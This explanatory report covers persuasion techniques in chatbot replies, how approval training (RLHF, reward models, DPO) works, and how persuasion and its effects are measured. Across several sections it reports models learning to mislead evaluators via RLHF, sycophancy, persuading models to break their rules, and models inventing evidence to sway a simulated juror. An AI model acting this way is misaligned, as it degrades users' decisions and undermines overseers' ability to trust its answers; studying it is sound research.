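# Persuasion techniques in language models trained on human approval

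## What persuasion is and how models are trained on human approval

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text that can change what people believe and do. Much of this text answers requests for information or advice in which nobody asked for persuasion. Researchers study which persuasive techniques appear in these replies, how much they affect people, and where they come from. One suspected source is a stage of training in which developers reward a model for replies that people rate highly. Most chatbots go through this stage after they have learned to imitate human text.

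Suppose someone about to start a new job asks a chatbot whether to buy a used car or take the bus. An invented reply might run:

> It's smart to work this out before your first day. A car needs insurance, fuel and repairs on top of its price, so if the bus gets you there on time, it will almost certainly cost you less. You can also read during the forty minutes on the bus, which you couldn't do while driving.

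The advice may well be good, but the reply also opens with a compliment, which makes the reader more receptive. It then makes a logical appeal, moving from reasons to a conclusion. The last sentence uses framing by presenting the journey as reading time instead of lost time. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) gives a more serious example. A student with depression asks a chatbot for help with falling behind on assignments. The student doesn't ask to be persuaded of anything, but the reply mentions that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode (social proof, an appeal to how many others are in the same position) and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40% (an appeal to evidence).

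### Techniques and effects

A persuasive technique is a recognisable move in a message that tends to shift belief, attitude or action. Very different techniques can serve the same goal. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, reprints three ways of urging a smoker to quit. One lists the diseases that smoking makes more likely, another emphasises the pain an early death would cause the family, and the third invents a finding that a single puff causes instant, irreversible brain damage. Researchers have not agreed on a list of techniques. The lists reviewed in the survey range from eight to 40 entries, so any count of techniques depends partly on which list is used.

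A persuasive effect is the change in attitude or behaviour that a conversation causes, compared with a control group. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured such effects in nine studies with 10,101 participants. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model or, in the control group, reading information cards. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows how much more a conversation persuades people than one-sided reading does.

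Poungpeth and colleagues warn that finding a persuasion technique in a message does not show that the message persuades. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. The compliment in the bus reply might have no effect, or might put some readers off.

### Where manipulation begins

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define persuasion as influence that a person can at least in theory resist, unlike coercion. It includes both manipulation and rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to convince, works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade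 the person's decision-making. The last condition excludes ordinary pleasantries. A compliment may exploit our weakness for people who like us, but a single friendly remark is unlikely to damage anyone's judgement.

Other accounts treat secrecy as central to manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists covertness as one of four dimensions, alongside incentives, intent and harm. Manipulation is often covert, but a definition shouldn't require it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes continual nagging and an open threat to sulk among the tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation, and the victim of either knows what is going on. The definition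 from El-Sayed and colleagues handles these cases better, and this report uses "manipulation" in that sense from here on.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion is hard to separate from manipulation in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites sound evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body. An appeal to emotion is not necessarily manipulative, because feelings can be relevant to a good decision. Rational persuasion can also cause harm. For example, honest arguments may convince someone to serve a child a nutritious meal when nobody knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

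### Whether persuasion requires intent

Ordinary usage suggests that persuasion has to be intentional. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?*, a chapter of a 2021 open textbook, lists the features that the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe finds in clear cases of persuasion. Someone intentionally succeeds in influencing another person's mental state through communication, and the other person has some freedom to refuse. If I tell you that I persuaded Casey to take a course, you will assume I meant to unless I say I did it "accidentally".

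Robert Gass and John Seiter, who wrote a widely used textbook on persuasion, are often associated with the view that intent is part of what separates persuasion from other influence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites them for it. Their position seems looser, because their definition, as given in LibreTexts' *Persuasion, Defined*, covers creating, reinforcing, modifying or extinguishing beliefs, attitudes and behaviours, and doesn't mention intent. *Embracing Divergence* (Gass and Seiter, 2004) also distinguishes pure from borderline cases of persuasion. They most likely mean that intent marks the clear cases and that influence without it is borderline.

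Chatbots are a borderline case, and much of the research on them drops the requirement of intent. Burtell and Woodside (2023) explain in *Artificial Influence* that a system may change users' beliefs in ways its designers never planned, and that it is hard to know whether to ascribe an intent to the system itself. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 became convinced, over many conversations, that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, which Google had not intended. The EU's AI Act partly drops the requirement. The passage quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, but it still requires the techniques to be subliminal or "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive.

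One could keep the requirement of intent and ask whether the model has intentions. Carroll and colleagues try to make that question answerable without any claim about machine minds. On their account, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. An experimenter could change how a system's actions influence people and watch whether it adapts to keep its influence. But several proposed criteria require access to the system's goals and its model of the world, which are implicit in a language model. So if the definition required intent, nobody could say whether most chatbot replies count as persuasion.

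Defining persuasion without intent also risks making the concept too broad to be much use, because almost any informative answer, even a train timetable, changes a belief. This report therefore distinguishes the techniques a reply contains from its effect and from the model's instructions. Here, persuasion means communication that tends to shift the beliefs, attitudes or actions of someone who is able to resist, whether or not anyone meant it to. Spontaneous persuasion is the use of persuasive techniques in an ordinary reply, without any instruction to persuade. Instructed persuasion comes from a model told to change someone's mind. In one condition of the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model had a covert goal, but the researchers did not tell it to use manipulative cues and told it not to deceive. This still counts as instructed persuasion because the model had a side to argue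 for.

### How approval training works

Carroll and colleagues name two ways a system can learn manipulation that no designer intended, and both apply to persuasion in general. First, human writing is full of persuasion, so a model that imitates it will pick up the habits. Second, when developers optimise a system on human feedback, the system can score better by influencing the people who give the feedback.

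In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to imitate an enormous body of text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). It can then continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions. Approval training helps turn it into an assistant. The term covers any training that rewards replies that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly. The standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually follows the recipe that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT.

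The method starts with demonstrations, which are good answers that people write to sample prompts. The model again learns by imitation, now from a smaller and more select group of writers, and it will pick up whatever persuasive habits they have.

Paired comparisons come next. The model produces two or more replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. People find it easier to be consistent when comparing replies than when scoring each out of ten. But the choice does not record the rater's reasons. If a rater prefers the bus reply to a drier version, the data do not show whether the compliment, the argument about costs or the thought of reading time persuaded the rater.

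Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two replies, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for reply A. The left-hand side is the probability that a person who sees x prefers A to B. The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula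 also assumes that everyone judges quality on the same scale. If half the raters love compliments and half dislike them just as strongly, compliments end up having no effect on the score, unless the prompt contains clues about who is asking.

The last step is optimisation. The chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of replies that score well. The quantity it maximises is

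E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

π is the model in training, and π₀ is the starting model, usually the one produced by the demonstration stage. E denotes an average over prompts x and the replies y that π generates to them, so the first term is the expected reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the replies that π generates. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as π more often generates replies that π₀ would rarely generate. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

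Developers penalise the chatbot for moving far from where it started because the reward model has only seen certain kinds of replies, and its scores become unreliable on replies unlike those. A high penalty weight, β, keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, while a low one lets a slight preference among raters grow into a strong habit. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, and it is based on the same two formulas.

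Neither formula has a term for persuasion, or for truth. Each matters to the outcome only so far as it moves r.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. R\* is the reward developers want a model to earn, such as the correctness of an answer. R-human is the rating people give, usually under time pressure. R-train is the automatic stand-in used in training, typically a reward model.

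In their programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed every one of a set of tests, 34 on average. Human evaluators had ten minutes per program and typically wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore built a training reward that checked only the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49. The reward was therefore a good model of the evaluators' judgments, including their failure to notice some errors.

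In the first gap, a reward model wrongly predicts what people like, and training can produce text that scores well but reads badly, such as the barely readable summaries from an earlier experiment with an automatic score. People see the problem and reject the output. Nobody notices the second gap, where people misjudge what is good, because the faulty reply looks fine to the people checking it. Wen and colleagues point to earlier findings that raters approve flawed replies that are assertive, long or sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests). A persuasive technique that wins approval without improving the answer belongs in this second gap.

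Researchers can at least calculate R\* for programs and reading-comprehension questions, but not for the question about the bus. This is because good advice there would leave the person better off some months later, which no rater can see.

### Whose approval

Annotator feedback comes from paid evaluators who follow written guidelines. They mostly judge answers to other people's questions and are not affected by the results. User feedback comes from the people who use the product, often as a thumbs up or down. Users know their own situation and care about the answer, but they follow no guidelines, and a click may reflect little more than how the reply made them feel. Chatbot Arena, a public website, falls in between. Visitors type their own prompts, read replies from two models and vote for the better reply. Wen and colleagues used these votes to train one of their reward models.

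With AI feedback, a model judges the responses, often against written principles. Anthropic introduced a version called Constitutional AI in 2022. People don't make the individual judgements, but they write the principles, and the judging model has learned from human text and usually from human ratings, so its judgements may reflect the raters' tastes. AI feedback counts as approval training to the extent that the judge imitates human approval. Rewards based on results a computer can check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct, do not count as approval training, though developers now use them heavily for mathematics and code.

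Developers have recently used all three kinds of feedback. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models describes a reward model trained on human preferences, alongside rule-based rewards and a model that grades answers against a reference. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that a GPT-4o update it had withdrawn within days for sycophancy had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to rank possible responses and that those rankings can be used to train later models. Companies seldom publish how much weight they give each kind of feedback, so it is hard for outsiders to trace a chatbot's habit to one group of raters.

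## How persuasive techniques and their effects are measured

Reading the bus reply is enough to tell whether it contains a compliment, but measuring whether the compliment made people more likely to take the bus requires comparing them with people who never read it. *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (2019) divides successful persuasion into the persuader's attempt and its uptake by the other person, and deals only with the attempt. Under the annotation guide in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), annotators likewise ignore whether a text persuaded them and judge whether it seems intended to persuade. This test is awkward to apply to chatbots, since there may be no intention behind what they write.

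### Lists of techniques

Most studies start from a fixed list of persuasion techniques. Research on chatbots commonly uses the list of 40 that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, in a study of how to persuade language models to break their own rules. It ranges from logical appeal, framing and complimenting to threats and false promises. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapted version with 42 entries. It defines logical appeal as using logic or reasoning to influence people, "not necessarily with lots of information". Almost any answer that gives a reason fits that definition, so a high count of logical appeals may only mean that a model gives reasons for its answers.

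*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) presents a version of the Zeng list alongside 23 techniques that Piskorski and colleagues compiled for online news, such as name-calling, slogans, straw men and whataboutism. A coder using the Zeng list would find at least three techniques in the bus reply, while one using the news list would probably find none.

Researchers can also derive the categories from the data. They describe in a few words what each reply does, or have a model do so, then group similar descriptions and name the groups. This can reveal habits that no existing list includes, but the groups depend on which texts are used and who names the groups, so studies are hard to compare. Some researchers combine the approaches. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, took 45 candidate strategies from older work on influence and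 merged those that proved indistinguishable in a pilot, which left 41. Five of the 41 never appeared in the 10,600 turns they then labeled.

A cheaper method counts words. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, score English text on 15 dimensions built from 55 features, mostly with word lists and simple rules. They score rare features as present or absent, and the others as

1 − e^(−0.5r)

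where r is the number of matches per 100 tokens. One match per 100 tokens gives 0.39, two give 0.63 and eight give 0.98. The same text always gets the same score, and anyone can trace the score to particular words. But "because" counts equally before a good reason and a bad one, and Gong and colleagues warn that their scores do not measure truth or sound reasoning.

### Agreement between coders

If two people can't agree on which replies contain a technique, a count of it means little. Raw agreement is a poor guide when the technique is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 replies and look for guilt:

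| | Coder B marks guilt | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A marks guilt | 4 | 4 |
| Coder A does not | 4 | 88 |

They agree on 92 replies, which sounds excellent. Yet when either coder marks a reply, the other confirms it only half the time. Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder had placed their marks at random. Each coder marks 8% of the replies, so by chance both would mark a reply with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, and neither would mark it with probability 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464. Therefore p_e = 0.8528 and κ = (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528), or about 0.46. If one coder marked nothing and the other marked 8% of the replies, they would also agree on 92% of them, but kappa would be zero. For a common technique, with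 46 of 100 replies marked by both coders, 46 by neither and four by each alone, 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.84.

When a study covers many techniques, measured agreement between coders also depends on how researchers average. For their audit of everyday conversations, Poungpeth and colleagues had two people label 53 model replies. Kappa was 0.85 when they pooled all the decisions, but 0.60 when they averaged over techniques, which gave rare techniques as much weight as common ones. On 65 Reddit comments, both figures were about 0.91. The human coders therefore agreed more about human writing than about model writing, so comparisons between the two call for some caution.

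### Models as judges

To avoid reading thousands of conversations by hand, researchers have a language model label them and then check a sample of the labels. These checks vary in strictness and in how much agreement they find. Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between their model judge and human annotators on 11 objectionable strategies in 30 conversations. But the annotators were reviewing the model's verdicts, and it is easier to agree with a given answer than to reach it independently. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) found a kappa of only 0.33 between GPT-4 and a human annotator, even though it used just three categories (logical, emotional and credibility appeals).

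Models also disagree with one another. Petrova and colleagues had three models label the same turns, and kappa between pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 for individual strategies. All three chose the same label for about a third of the turns. They agreed more on the coarser question of whether a turn was persuasion or conversation management, such as a greeting, with agreement of 84–88% and kappa of 0.66–0.75.

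Judges do better when they have a record to check against, which is possible for invented evidence but not for framing or compliments. Wei and colleagues found that their judge could not reliably spot invented evidence when simply asked to, so they gave it the numbered evidence in each case and had it list every specific fact, such as a named witness or a date, that matched no item.

### Probes of a model's activations

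A probe skips the written verdict and reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Jaipersaud and colleagues used linear probes, which calculate

softmax(W h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to one. They trained separate probes for the type of appeal, for the listener's personality and for whether the persuasion succeeded, using roughly 100 artificial conversations per class. Once a model has processed a conversation, running a probe costs almost nothing, so researchers can apply it after every turn or even every token.

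On real conversations between people, the probe for persuasion success worked best around the middle, where listeners usually said whether they would donate to a charity. In one failed attempt, its estimate of success dropped sharply when the listener refused, then rose again at "Have a nice day!" because the probe had partly learned to detect friendliness.

These probes also read the activations of a small Llama model as it processed conversations written by others. They show what a reader can detect in the text, but they can't show whether a persuading model represents a technique before using it. Researchers would have to probe the model that writes the messages to find that out. Even then, information can be present in the activations without influencing the output, so they would also have to alter the activations and see whether the writing changed.

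### Estimating an effect

Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, talk to a model about it, and rate it again. Their average rises from 50 to 62. A control group talks about something else, and its average rises from 50 to 53. The persuasive effect is

(62 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 9 pp

The control group's answers may change because the first question made them think, or because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so subtracting the control group's change removes these influences. Subtraction is less good at removing participants' wish to please the researchers, because people who have just heard a one-sided argument can guess what the researchers hope to see more easily than people who have chatted about something neutral.

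The measured size of an effect depends on what the control group does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The one-sided cards that Akbulut and colleagues used are a tougher comparison. An early Anthropic study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), had a weaker control. Participants rated claims from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument of about 250 words. The control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed. This is some evidence against careless answering, but because people hold firm views about such facts, it is little evidence of how far their views on, say, the regulation of AI companions would have drifted without any argument.

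Asking people whether a message was persuasive is quicker than measuring whether it changed their attitudes, but less informative. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude after correcting for measurement error. Researchers can't use that correlation to determine which of two messages works better, because people who like a conclusion may both rate the message highly and hold the attitude it recommends.

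Listeners' impressions also do not reliably identify techniques. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the model to persuade only by giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Listeners still rated it above professional fundraisers on all seven persuasive mechanisms in the questionnaire, including emotional ones. The researchers suggest that a general sense of having been convinced may have influenced every answer.

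### Attitudes, behaviour and time

A change in people's ratings need not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both support for real petitions and whether people signed them with their name and email address. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (r = 0.05), though with so few points the data are also compatible with a true correlation of 0.5 in either direction. A second experiment, with eight strategies, also found no clear relationship. In that experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. This may be partly because the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the cause,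 and raised signing mainly among those who already did.

The measured effect also depends on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation within a survey moved views on universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, which the researchers translate into a 21-point change in a vote. Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly when the subject arose would change the vote by an estimated 1 point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The two settings differed in more than secrecy, since people in the survey were also paid to concentrate on a single topic, which few people do when they use a chatbot.

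Follow-up surveys measure how much of an effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted people five to ten months after their contest between models and human persuaders and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The remaining effect is hard to explain as participants trying to please the researchers during the original experiment.

### Why correlations mislead

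A technique can accompany large changes without causing them, because persuaders adapt to their listeners. Suppose 100 receptive people will move 10 points whatever anyone says to them, and 100 resistant people will move 2. Compliments have no effect, but the persuader finds receptive people more pleasant and compliments 80 of them, against 20 of the resistant ones. The people who received compliments then move 8.4 points on average and the rest 3.6, so compliments appear to add 4.8 points. If a coin toss had decided who received compliments, both groups would have moved about 6 points.

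PersuasionForGood is a collection of 1,017 online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings from the task to the charity Save the Children. *Persuasion for Good* (2019), the original study, labelled ten persuasion strategies in part of the collection and found that explaining how to donate was associated with more donations. It noted that the explanations may not have caused the donations, since people who already meant to give may have been more likely to ask how.

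Petrova and colleagues relabelled the whole collection with their 41 strategies, grouped into 11 categories. Knowing which categories a conversation contained barely helped to predict a donation. The pseudo-R², a rough counterpart to the share of variance explained, was about 0.015. Given one conversation that ended in a donation and one that didn't, a model using only the categories would identify the one that ended in a donation 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This doesn't show that the techniques are useless, because the typical conversation contained four or five strategies, 72% of conversations included some appeal to norms, morality or values, and labelling errors tend to hide real associations.

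Guilt stood out because people donated in 32.7% of the 104 conversations that contained it, compared with 56.0% of the others. The gap was about 23 points with each of the three models' labels, even though all three found guilt in the same conversation only 16 times. A quirk of one labeller is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. But the models all read the same conversations, so we can't tell from their agreement whether guilt put people off or persuaders turned to guilt after a refusal.

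The timing suggests that refusals account for at least part of the gap. When guilt first appeared early, 45.9% donated, compared with 34.3% when it first appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it first appeared late. Donations were still less common with early guilt than with no guilt, but with 37 such conversations the difference was not statistically significant. By contrast, donations were more common in conversations that contained reciprocity, such as offering to match a gift, than in the rest (72.2% compared with 52.2%). The example Petrova and colleagues give, "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself," apparently came after the listener had already agreed to donate.

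Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers can record. Wei and colleagues had models argue for convictions in historical criminal trials. They adjusted for case difficulty, model and prompt before correlating the models' strategies with a simulated juror's belief. A model that changed tactics because a juror seemed doubtful could still distort the result.

Random assignment avoids this problem. In the second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight strategies, so a listener's mood could not influence which one the model received. All eight raised signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. These are the effects of the instructions rather than of the techniques alone, since a model told to stir emotion may also write longer messages, make fewer factual claims, or use techniques outside its instructions. To isolate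 the compliment in the bus reply, researchers would have to randomly assign readers to see the same reply with or without its first sentence. That test would not measure the compliment's effect in a real back-and-forth conversation.

### What simulated users can show

Many experiments replace the human listener with another language model. Simulated users are well suited to testing whether a chatbot uses a technique, because researchers can run thousands of conversations, present different chatbots with the same user personality, and explore distressing subjects without hurting anyone. Poungpeth and colleagues simulated both sides of 6,000 conversations, with 15 styles of user response. Real users write differently, so a technique may appear more or less often with them.

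Language models are a fairly unreliable way to measure the effects of persuasive techniques. Anthropic reported in 2024 that models' persuasiveness scores correlated poorly with human judgements. Models have improved a lot since, but *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) still found systematic differences between models and people who had said online which replies changed their view. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They were also harder to persuade when asked to observe a conversation instead of playing the person in it. An experiment that used models as listeners could easily overestimate how well citing experts works.

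In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), 45 people reviewed 149 conversations between models and mostly found the simulated listener's changes of mind reasonable in direction and size. This supports using simulated listeners to compare persuaders under fixed rules, but people who find a change of mind reasonable would not necessarily change their own minds after the same conversation.

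### Tracing a technique to a stage of training

Poungpeth and colleagues found that models from different developers favour different techniques, which they attribute to training data, RLHF and other choices made after pretraining. Their audit cannot separate these causes, because the models differ in all of them. A better method is to save copies of one model after pretraining, after training on demonstrations and after approval training, then give each copy the same prompts. Coders who don't know which copy wrote a reply label the techniques in it. If compliments become common only after approval training, that stage is the likely source. If they are already common after training on demonstrations, the model probably learned them by imitation.

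Wei and colleagues trained small models to shift the simulated juror's belief and compared them before and after training. With a stubborn juror, the average number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The reward was for persuasion itself, so the result doesn't show what a reward for approval would do.

Comparing how often a model uses persuasive techniques at different stages of training is difficult. Researchers have to show a model fresh from pretraining a few sample exchanges before it will answer reliably, and those samples can introduce techniques of their own. Training may also lengthen replies, and a longer reply has room for more techniques, so counts should be compared at similar lengths. Even a clear increase at the approval stage could come from the new prompts used there. To attribute it to approval, researchers would have to train two copies of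 the same model on the same prompts, rewarding one for human approval and the other for something else, such as correct answers.

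## The techniques models use when nobody asks them to persuade

Most research on persuasion by language models tests models that were told to persuade, so it is little help in identifying the techniques they use unprompted. Poungpeth and colleagues instead gave five models ordinary questions and counted the persuasive techniques in the answers.

### How the audit worked

The questions came from the ten most upvoted posts in each of four Reddit forums, which cover marketing, mental health, politics and simple explanations of how things work. The researchers turned each post into a one-sentence question. One was why so many more people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. Another was whether using a promotion service called PromoSM could get a YouTube channel suspended.

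A model playing the user then continued the conversation in one of 15 styles, such as venting, correcting the chatbot, telling an anecdote or asking for facts. It stopped once the user seemed to have the information they wanted. The simulated user and the chatbot had separate prompts, so an instruction to be argumentative could not leak from one to the other. Forty questions, 15 styles and five models make 3,000 combinations. Each was run with two versions of the chatbot's prompt, one plain and one with an instruction to persuade, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

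The plain prompt asked the model to "generate the next response AI would make" instead of just passing on the user's message. The models were therefore playing the part of an AI, which may have exaggerated some of their mannerisms.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five audited models, labelled each reply with up to three techniques from the Zeng list of 40. The audit's kappas of 0.60 and 0.85 measure agreement between two human coders, not between Gemini and people. To check Gemini, the researchers used looser scores and accepted a label if either human had chosen it. On the usual reading of those scores, at least one of Gemini's labels matched a human's in 98.1% of replies, but only 58.3% of all its labels did. Perhaps four in ten of the labels behind the results are therefore labels neither human would have chosen.

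### What the models did

Of 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one technique, and 35 of the 40 techniques appeared at least once. Logical appeal was the most common, in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing, in 34.3%. The next most common were reflective thinking (helping users examine their own reasons, often by asking a question), encouragement, evidence-based persuasion and appeals to positive emotion.

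The techniques varied widely by topic. Logical appeals appeared in 82.0% of replies to the requests for explanations, 78.0% of those about marketing and 75.9% of those about politics. In mental health conversations, encouragement was the main technique, appearing in 53.1% of replies compared with 19.6% overall. If each forum contributed about the same number of replies, encouragement appeared in only about 8% of replies on the other topics, and logical appeals in about 40% of those on mental health. Affirmation, compliments and attempts to build a sense of togetherness were also more common in mental health conversations.

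Poungpeth and colleagues consider this shift arguably appropriate, but worry that so much encouragement could validate harmful beliefs or put people off seeking professional help. Whether it does depends on what the chatbot encourages, and the label is the same whether a reply encourages someone to see a doctor or to stop taking their medication.

The models also had different profiles:

| Model | Techniques it used more than the average across models |
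|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Logical appeal (+9.2 pp), evidence-based persuasion (+8.0 pp) |
| GPT-5 | Framing (+8.3 pp) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reciprocity (+7.5 pp), reflective thinking (+6.9 pp) |
| Qwen3 | Positive emotion (+11.1 pp), affirmation (+7.3 pp), encouragement (+5.4 pp), shared values (+3.4 pp) |

Reciprocity on this list means adapting to the other person's arguments or style, sometimes by restating what they said, rather than returning favours. Poungpeth and colleagues single out no technique for the fifth model, DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the profiles are not a guide to what each company's chatbot does now.

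The user's style mattered much less than the topic. Logical appeal was the most common technique in all 15 styles, even when the user was venting. Still, compliments were 16.4 points more common when users told anecdotes, and evidence was 11.8 points more common when they asked factual questions. Poungpeth and colleagues also found that the overall density of persuasion hardly changed with style, but it had little room to change because nearly every reply had at least one technique and their method allowed at most three.

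### Compared with people on Reddit

For a human comparison, the researchers labelled 372 of the most upvoted comments under the same posts, and only 63.4% contained a technique. The table shows three techniques that differed a lot. Its approximate figures come from adding or subtracting the published differences.

| Technique | Models, ordinary replies | Reddit comments | Models told to persuade |
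|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Framing | 34.3% | about 5% | about 53% |
| Reflective thinking | about 21% | about 3% | 3.7% |

The Reddit commenters relied more than the models on negative emotion (by 10.3 points) and personal testimony (by 7.8 points). They also used threats, which never appeared in the models' replies. Compliments were about equally common among the commenters and the models.

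These commenters are not experts in persuasion and may not be experts in the subject, so the comparison can't show how models differ from skilled human persuaders. The comments also aren't typical of Reddit, because the researchers chose them for their upvotes. Many commenters may not have been trying to advise anyone, since jokes can easily reach the top of a thread. Chatbot replies also tend to be longer, which leaves more room for techniques. Gemini labeled the comments less reliably, giving at least one correct label in only 73.3% of its test cases.

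The gap between 63.4% and nearly 100% therefore probably reflects length and purpose more than persuasion. The difference in the mix of techniques is more convincing evidence. Even among comments that contained some technique, only about 36% made a logical appeal.

Poungpeth and colleagues interpret this mix using the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. It distinguishes a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they respond to cues such as emotion or who is speaking. On their reading, models persuade mostly through the central route and people mostly through the peripheral one. But the routes describe how readers process a message, and the audit had no human readers. Someone who skims a chatbot's reply may find it reassuring that the reply gives reasons, yet not weigh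 any of them.

### When models are told to persuade

When told to persuade, the models made more logical appeals and used far more framing. Reflective thinking fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7% of replies. This makes sense, because an open question invites the user to reach a different conclusion. Gemini could give each reply only three labels, so more framing left fewer for other techniques, which may explain part of the drop. The persuasive prompt also asked the model to act as an expert in simplifying complex information, which alone could have changed its style.

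Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that persuasion in earlier research, where models tried to be as persuasive as possible, bears little resemblance to persuasion in everyday conversations. This seems too strong, since logical appeal and framing were the two most common techniques with both prompts. The ordinary replies differ mainly in leaving more of the thinking to the user.

Further training can also change how much a model persuades without being asked. *Emergent Persuasion*, a study published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares two ways of giving a model personality traits. Fine-tuning the model on examples made it more likely to persuade unprompted, but altering its internal activations did not reliably do so. A model fine-tuned on persuasion about harmless topics also became more likely to persuade on controversial and harmful ones. The fine-tuning trained models to imitate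 examples, so a model can learn to persuade unprompted without being rewarded for winning approval.

### Is giving a reason persuasion?

The figure of 7,654 out of 7,657 is less striking given how broadly Poungpeth and colleagues define persuasion. In one of the examples they gave Gemini, a chatbot explains that nicotine patches reduce cravings by supplying a lower dose of nicotine without the harmful chemicals in cigarettes, and they code this as a logical appeal. By that standard, a pharmacist who explains how a medicine works is persuading the customer. Consistent with this, logical appeals were most common in the replies to people who had asked for an explanation.

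Other entries on the list are nearly as easy to satisfy. A question to the user can count as reflective thinking, and a statistic as evidence-based persuasion. Almost every helpful answer explains, cites or asks something, and so contains a "technique".

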